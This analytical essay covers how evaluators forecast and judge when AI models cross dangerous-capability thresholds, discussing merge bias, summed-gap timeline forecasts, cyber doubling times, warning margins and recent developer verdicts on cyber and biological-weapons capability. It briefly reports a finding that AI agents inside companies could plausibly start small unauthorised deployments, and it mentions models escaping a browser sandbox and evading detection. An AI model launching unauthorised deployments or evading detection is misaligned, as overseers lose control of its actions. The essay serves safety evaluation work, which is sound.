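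A common planning method, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), estimates a project's length from the path that managers expect to take longest. In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) examined the size and direction of the errors that PERT's assumptions introduce. Ballesteros-Pérez writes in *M-PERT* that the original method significantly underestimates the average length of a project because it neglects merge bias, the added delay from having to wait for the last of several paths to finish. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project where the error was very large, and finds that such errors occur when several parallel paths have similar average lengths and very uncertain ones. Five AI abilities that might each arrive at any time in a two-year period fit that description well.

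If one component is clearly behind the rest, there is little or no merge bias. When four of the five components have already crossed their thresholds, the expected date of the last crossing is the remaining component's own expected date, 12 months from now.

Alternative pathways make the expected date earlier, because the threshold is reached as soon as any one pathway is complete. The expected date falls from 20 months with one pathway of five components to about 18 with two independent pathways of that size, and to about 16 with four such pathways. If two pathways share four of their five components, it falls only to 19.4 months.

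An alternative shortens the time estimate most when it replaces the only component still missing. If four components have crossed their thresholds and there are two independent ways to supply the fifth, the expected wait falls from 12 months to 8. This is one more reason to keep looking for alternatives to the missing component.

### Do AI abilities advance together?

If the five dates always move together, there is no merge bias, and the last component is expected in 12 months. The table shows the results when the dates are partly correlated, using a multivariate normal distribution to link them.

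| Correlation between the dates | Expected date of the last component | Chance that all five cross by month 12 | Month by which there is a 10% chance that all five have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20.0 months | 3% | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | 17.6 months | 17% | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.3 months | 24% | 7.1 |
| 1 (move together) | 12.0 months | 50% | 2.4 |

The last column matters most for safety, because a developer wants to be ready even if a model reaches the threshold early. Someone who wrongly assumed independence could start preparing more than a year too late.

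Benchmark scores suggest that AI abilities rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

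Much of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks for release date. The main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall is wide and includes zero, but a large common factor probably remains.

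These percentages can't go directly into the table above because they measure whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. Merge bias depends instead on whether the other abilities also arrive later than expected when one does. Abilities can also improve at the same rate and still reach their thresholds at different times. METR found horizons for computer use at least 40 times shorter than those for software. If both doubled every four months and the pathway required the same horizon on each, computer use would reach its threshold at least 21 months after software.

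There is also evidence that models' profiles are uneven. Zhu predicted scores on each of four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors explained 81% of the variation and a single index explained 77%, but this small advantage reversed when he used a different family of statistical methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds that one number predicts scores well, although one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

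Abilities may have become less correlated since developers began training models to reason step by step. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component explains 92% of the variation on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. The first group contained eight models and the second only four, so this is weak evidence and mainly a reason to collect more data.

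The cause of the common factor matters for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

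Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern, which it calls "Claudiness" and sees as some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline significant, and it covers models from 2025 and earlier.

In a contingent world, a dangerous ability that few customers want could lag behind the others for years. Evading detection may be an example, since Irregular found almost no improvement in it from one model to another, even though success on long attacks doubled. But the lag would depend on developers' decisions, and a developer that began training on related tasks could close the gap quickly, so it would be unwise to count on it lasting. An evaluator can estimate when models will reach the threshold under both a low and a high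 correlation between abilities, and schedule safeguards according to the earlier date.

### Adding the gaps or taking the longest

Suppose Maria needs three months to learn to ice cakes and one month to learn to drive. If she can practise both in the same weeks, she will have both skills in three months. If she has to finish one before starting the other, she will need four. When a model's component abilities improve in parallel, the right estimate is the longest of their individual times, but forecasters sometimes add the times together.

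The best-known example is one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Their preferred method, called "benchmarks and gaps", has these steps:

1. Forecast when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks.
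2. List what a system at that level would still lack.
3. Turn the list into milestones, each strictly harder than the one before.
4. Estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate each milestone from the next.
5. Add up the months.
6. Adjust for AI speeding up its own development, and for companies having better models than they have released.

The estimates in step 4 are ranges. Lifland's middle estimates were:

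| Gap | Months |
|---|---|
| Completing projects that take a person about a month | 18 |
| Handling large and complex code | 3 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 |
| Anything missing from the list | 5.5 |

These add up to 42.5 months, while the longest gap is 18. The total is reasonable if each figure covers only the work that remains after the previous milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic designed the milestones with this in mind. For example, Lifland put the gap for connected projects at 1.4 months because he thought a model that had come so far would already have most of the necessary skills. An evaluator who measured every gap from today's models and added them up would count the same months several times. If the gaps close in parallel, the estimate should start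 from the longest one, with an allowance for merge bias.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were correlated at 0.7. When forecasters add the gaps, correlation leaves the average total unchanged but makes very early and very late dates more likely. When they take the longest gap instead, correlation also makes the average date earlier.

With this method, Jurkovic's median date was 2027, Lifland's was 2028, and the median for a group of professional forecasters at FutureSearch was 2032. Much of the disagreement was about individual gaps. For example, Jurkovic expected the gap for working without tests or detailed instructions to take three months to close, while FutureSearch expected more than 18.

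Critics objected that the method made little use of the benchmark it was named after. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used date ranges they chose by judgment. Critics also doubted that anyone could list the gaps in advance, since closing the known ones tends to reveal more. The last row of the table allows 5.5 months for these additional gaps, but that figure is a guess. The forecasters acknowledged that no existing benchmark could settle their estimates of the gaps.

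Another objection was that the assumed growth in time horizons could make the distance to the required level hardly matter. Both forecasters gave a probability of at least 40% to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 45 months in total (4.5 / 0.1), so the forecast date is less than four years away however high the required level is. Lifland has since treated the 10% reduction as uncertain and allowed the acceleration to begin later.

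The forecasters also found a bug that made partly automated research speed up progress too much. In their example, the code multiplied the pace of progress by about 3.1 at the halfway point, when they had intended about 1.9. They estimate that the bug moved the model's median date by about nine months.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of its original methods with the *AI Futures Model*. The model extends METR's trend in time horizons to the level that full automation of coding would require, and estimates how computing power, staff and automation change the pace of progress. It puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier forecast.

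This change is not evidence that adding gaps had produced too early a date, because AI Futures Project compared the new model with the simpler of its two old methods, which had no list of gaps. The largest part of the five-year difference between them, about two years, came from expecting AI to help less before coding is fully automated. About one more year came from slower growth in computing power and staff.

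Using a single trend doesn't remove the gaps either, because the forecaster has to include them in the required level. For the simpler method in April 2025, Lifland required a horizon of ten years, partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work. His range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic required only a month and a half. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would take 28 months to grow from Jurkovic's middle estimate to Lifland's. A list of gaps at least shows which difficulty a forecaster expects to take longest, so others can dispute that estimate or design a test for it.

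### Cyber doubling times

AISI's measurements of cyber ability show how quickly a trend can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024 at an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

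For example, AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours, a 30-fold increase, would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. By May 2026, less than eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was passing all of AISI's tasks of that length.

The faster trend did not depend on any one model, because the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. The main weakness was that the top of the scale had only six tasks, too few to show how reliability falls as tasks get longer. AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. Attackers don't have this limit, so the measured horizons are too low for judging what they could do.

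AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold. To get a date from a doubling time, an evaluator also needs to know the level that ability must reach, when the other required abilities will reach their own levels, and a reason to expect the pace to continue. AISI's narrow tasks cover only some of the abilities that a real attack needs. If evading defenders is the last ability to reach its required level, a shorter doubling time for the others won't change the date.

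### Sudden completion and the warning margin

A model's chance of completing a pathway can rise suddenly even when its separate abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a pathway has 20 equally hard, independent steps, and the model's failure rate on each step halves every six months.

| Month | Success on each step | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 6 | 90% | 12% |
| 12 | 95% | 36% |
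| 18 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 24 | 98.75% | 78% |

Between months 6 and 18, the success rate on each step rises by 7.5 percentage points, while the success rate on the whole chain rises by 48. Someone tracking only the whole chain would see almost nothing at first and then a rapid rise.

A single lagging component can have the same effect. If a new training method raised only model X's fifth component to 0.95, its chance of completing the pathway would jump from 8% to 73%. AISI may have seen something similar when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower weeks after the earlier version failed. AISI points out that such jumps don't always require a new model release, so developers also need to test versions between releases.

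Developers can allow for sudden rises by leaving a warning margin, which is the distance below the threshold at which they start preparing. The margin has to allow enough time to build the safeguards, for the wait between tests, and to run and analyse the test. If these take six months, three months and one month, the margin is ten months, which the developer then has to convert into a score.

Suppose the threshold in the 20-step example is a 50% chance of completing the chain. The model will cross it a little after month 15, so preparations should begin around month 5, when the model completes the chain about 10% of the time. End-to-end tests can give some warning at that rate, but all ten runs would still fail about a third of the time.

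If failure rates halve every three months instead, the warning has to come when the model completes the chain about once in 4,500 attempts. No practical number of end-to-end runs would detect a success rate that low. But the model would already succeed at each step 66% of the time, which is easy to measure. So when progress is fast, developers have to base the warning on component scores, or on how far the model gets along the chain.

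The margin also needs to allow for the trend being wrong. Suppose a developer needs ten months' warning before a model reaches an eight-hour cyber horizon. With a doubling time of eight months, it would start preparing when the horizon reached 3.4 hours. If the true doubling time were 4.7 months, the developer would have less than six months, too little even to build the safeguards. To get ten months, it would have to start at 1.8 hours, and even that would have been too late at the pace of the models that followed.

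## Choosing a rule for the decision and reporting the result

Model X has a mean score of 0.77, a lowest score of 0.10 and about an 8% chance of completing the pathway. All three figures are correct, and which one an evaluator should use depends on the decision.

| Decision | What to use | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Rule the threshold out for now | The highest plausible score on a component that every pathway needs | Someone finds a substitute for that component |
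| Start safeguards early | The chance of success on the most favourable credible pathway | The pathway turns out not to be available |
| Follow progress over time | The average score | One ability is missing and the others hide it |
| Choose the next test | Each component's importance to the whole pathway | The list of pathways is incomplete |

### What each decision needs

To rule a threshold out, an evaluator has to show that every pathway needs a certain component and that the model is clearly below the required level on it. Suppose a model crosses the threshold when it can complete a pathway half the time. Its success rate on the necessary component then has to be clearly below 50%. If the model succeeds at that component in 2 of 20 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 30% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval), which leaves a margin of 20 points for problems such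 as weak elicitation. If it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts (30%), its true rate could be as high as 52%, so the evaluator can't rule the threshold out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust, a judgement that depends on one missing ability.

A developer deciding when to start building safeguards should look at the credible pathway that is easiest for the model. A pathway is credible if specialists can explain how someone would complete every stage with people and tools that exist or soon will. For example, a tool that completes the fifth stage half the time would raise X's chance from 8% to 39%. The developer should plan for 39% as soon as such a tool looks likely, because the safeguards may take longer to build than the tool.

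Averages are good enough for tracking progress as long as the evaluator uses the same tasks and weights for every model. A rising average is a reason to check the separate scores again.

When choosing the next test, an evaluator should consider both how important each component is and how uncertain its score is. If X succeeds at its first component in 19 of 20 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. If it succeeds at its fifth in 2 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The two ranges are almost equally wide, but varying the first component's rate across its range changes X's estimated chance of completing the pathway by only about 2 percentage points, while doing the same for the fifth changes it by about 21. Another 20 attempts at the fifth component would therefore be much more useful than another 20 at the first.

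### False alarms and missed crossings

A false alarm means paying for safeguards that the model doesn't yet need, while a missed crossing leaves a dangerous model in use without them. Let C be the cost of the safeguards and H the harm they would prevent if the model has crossed the threshold. Starting the safeguards is worthwhile when the probability that the model has crossed is greater than C / H.

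If the harm is 50 times the cost, the cut-off is 2%. An evaluator who is 95% sure that the model is below the threshold should still recommend the safeguards. Nobody can estimate the harm precisely, but halving or doubling it would still leave the cut-off at only 4% or 1%. Cheap precautions, such as isolating the computers that run the model, are worth taking at a lower probability than expensive ones, such as halting development.

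False alarms also harm legitimate users, though. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's extra safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic could not always tell biological weapons research from medical research, and chose to block suspicious activity without waiting for certainty.

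A developer can make safeguards less disruptive by making them more precise. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives. It continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. That seems better than declaring the model less capable because its filters are annoying. The evaluator should first judge how close the model is to the threshold, and leave the safeguards' drawbacks to the decision that follows.

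### OpenAI's Critical verdict

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical level. Although the evaluations were still preliminary, OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

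On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the level. This is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out", which means only that the company no longer has a convincing argument that the model lacks a necessary ability. To show that the model has crossed the threshold, the company needs evidence for every component of at least one pathway.

The threshold has two conditions joined by OR, and each contains several requirements joined by AND. The first condition concerns zero-day exploits, which attack through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The table shows OpenAI's evidence beside the results from Irregular, the testing company whose short challenges and long scenarios appeared earlier.

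| Wording of the threshold | Evidence from OpenAI | Evidence from Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| **First condition** | | |
| "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks through unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Several unknown flaws found and exploited in real software and mobile devices |
| "of all severity levels" | High-severity flaws tested, but no breakdown by level | High-impact flaws found, but no breakdown by level |
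| "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | One hardened browser and one hardened operating system described | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| "without human intervention" | Experts led the main assessment | The model received an objective, with no planted flaw or set route |
| **OR second condition** | | |
| "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | No complete attack described | At least one success in 9 of 10 long scenarios |
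| "against hardened targets" | The same browser and operating system | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | No test of this described | Long scenarios that required the model to plan and adapt |

On Irregular's test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, but neither model solved any labelled Elite. The labels are predictions of difficulty, and they don't seem very accurate, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). The failures on Elite challenges are therefore a reason to doubt the verdict, but they don't measure Astra's limits precisely.

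"Hardened" may also mean different things in the two assessments. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, the testers had switched off the sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. Irregular notes that a complete attack would also have needed a way out of the sandbox. In OpenAI's assessment, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox, so OpenAI tested an ability that Irregular's challenge didn't require, although the two may not have used the same browser.

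OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, describes Astra's abilities in terms close to the first condition. But it refers to "many well-protected systems" instead of hardened critical ones, and to working "without a person guiding each step" instead of without human intervention. A model that occasionally needed a person to fix its tools could work without step-by-step guidance and still fall short of the threshold.

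The public evidence is strong that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them. It is weakest on whether Astra can do this against "many" hardened targets, since OpenAI described only two. Irregular's finding doesn't refute the verdict, because a model that fails against some hardened targets may succeed against many others, but it makes the missing count of hardened targets more important.

The doubt mattered much less for the decision about safeguards. The company had begun strengthening them in August, when it knew only that it could no longer rule the level out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its rules require protections even for internal use of such a model, so waiting until release would have been too late.

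Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports the second condition more directly, despite the missing security team and the configuration error. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also placed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at the Critical level.

### Anthropic's verdicts on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds in this area. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and deploy it. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

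Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, names four:

- It rarely comes up with new ideas.
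- Its strategic judgment is poor.
- Its technical calibration is poor, so it presents guesses and optimistic plans with too much confidence.
- It makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

Anthropic treats these components as missing. They are all abilities of a good researcher, and a test of factual knowledge would probably not reveal any of them.

The two verdicts rest on different standards of proof. For CB-1, Anthropic admits that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has passed the threshold, and assumes it has. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of practical virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22.

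A third test required designs to meet five criteria at once for each of ten targets, and the model managed this for only one target. An evaluator using the weakest-link rule might have ruled out CB-1 on this result. Anthropic did not, because the automatic marking could reject designs that would work and accept designs that wouldn't.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on people's judgment. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert had yet given any model a 4. CB-2 requires roughly a 4, so the ratings suggest the model falls well short. However, the chemists disagreed widely. Two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0.

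Another exercise suggests a smaller shortfall. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, although the experts were better at spotting small technical problems. The teams only had to write a plan, so the exercise doesn't show how they would have done in a laboratory.

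The verdict also depends on what the team can do for itself. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A well-resourced team would presumably employ some scientists who could catch at least some of these errors, so the fourth weakness may not limit the users CB-2 describes. Such a team would find it harder to supply new ideas and strategic judgment, since these are much of what it would want the specialist for.

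MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that the verdict depends on tests that people have to run. Such tests are slow and usually small, so evaluators may judge a new model by comparing it with the last one instead. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* describes an earlier verdict reached this way, which held that Opus 5 had not passed because Mythos had not and the two were about equally capable. This saves work, but evaluators still need to judge models against the threshold itself from time to time, because a series of modest improvements could eventually cross it without any single comparison showing it.

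The same review questions why Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5, which looked slightly better at virology. Anthropic's explanation was partly that Opus 5 tends to check its own work unproductively and overcomplicate tasks. Users might be able to correct these habits with better instructions. A weakness can support the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the evaluators have tried seriously to fix it.

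The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now concerns replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model might have met the old wording and not the new one, because it could save a team months of work without replacing the team's best scientist. A report should therefore quote the version of the threshold it applies.

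Anthropic has allowed for some of this uncertainty in its safeguards. In June it judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still restricted access to sensitive biology research, and did the same for Opus 5.5. Like OpenAI, it acted before it was sure that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, but gave it the protections it had used for Opus 5.

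### Few developers publish their pathways

Outsiders can check verdicts like these only if they know what the developer thinks a model would have to do to cross the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

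Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the causal pathways leading to harm. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling and xAI scored 31%, while the other ten developers scored between 4% and 29%. Meta names dangerous outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, then describes how each could happen and lists abilities that would make it possible. An evaluator could turn much of this into components and pathways. But none of the twelve developers published probability or severity scores for its scenarios, so nobody outside the companies could use them to calculate a model's distance to a threshold.

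None of the developers committed to updating their risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. If a tester discovered a new pathway, the policies did not commit the developer to adding it to the list.

xAI's policy also shows why a threshold should be fixed before the results are in. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

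Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' policies, and Anthropic has replaced the one they scored. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their evidence in system cards rather than in their policies. The low scores show that the policies committed companies to publishing very little about pathway models, but the companies may still have such models.

### A completed form for model X

Suppose evaluators have tested model X 20 times on each component, and the threshold is a 50% chance of completing the pathway in one attempt.

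| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | At least a 50% chance of the outcome in one attempt, without human help |
| Pathways | One known: components 1 AND 2 AND 3 AND 4 AND 5. Specialists looked for alternatives and found none |
| Test conditions | Best available tools, safety filters off, each component tested from a fresh start |
| Successes out of 20 | 19, 19, 19, 18 and 2 |
| Binding component | Component 5 |
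| Averaging rule | Mean score of 0.77 |
| Weakest-link rule | Lowest score of 0.10, at least 40 points too low |
| Pathway rule | 0.077 if the stages are independent, 42 points too low |
| Uncertainty | Component 5 could be between 3% and 30%, so the whole pathway is unlikely to exceed 30%, however the stages are related. No end-to-end test yet |
| Verdict | Below the threshold, as long as component 5 is necessary and the model has only one attempt |
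| Safeguards | Start now, because only one ability is missing |
| Next tests | More attempts at component 5, a second search for substitutes, then an end-to-end test |
| What would change the verdict | A score of about 0.65 on component 5, a substitute that works that often, or a threshold that allows up to ten attempts at each stage |
| Valid until | The next model version or a major improvement in its tools |

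The 0.65 is the level at which X would complete the pathway half the time if its other scores stayed the same. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can use the form to say exactly why. For example, they might know of a substitute for component 5 or think an attacker would get more than one attempt.

A form for model Y would show nearly the same result under the pathway rule, but the evaluators couldn't reach the same verdict. Y could complete the pathway up to 60% of the time if its successes tend to occur together, so the evaluators would have to run an end-to-end test before ruling out that Y has crossed the threshold.
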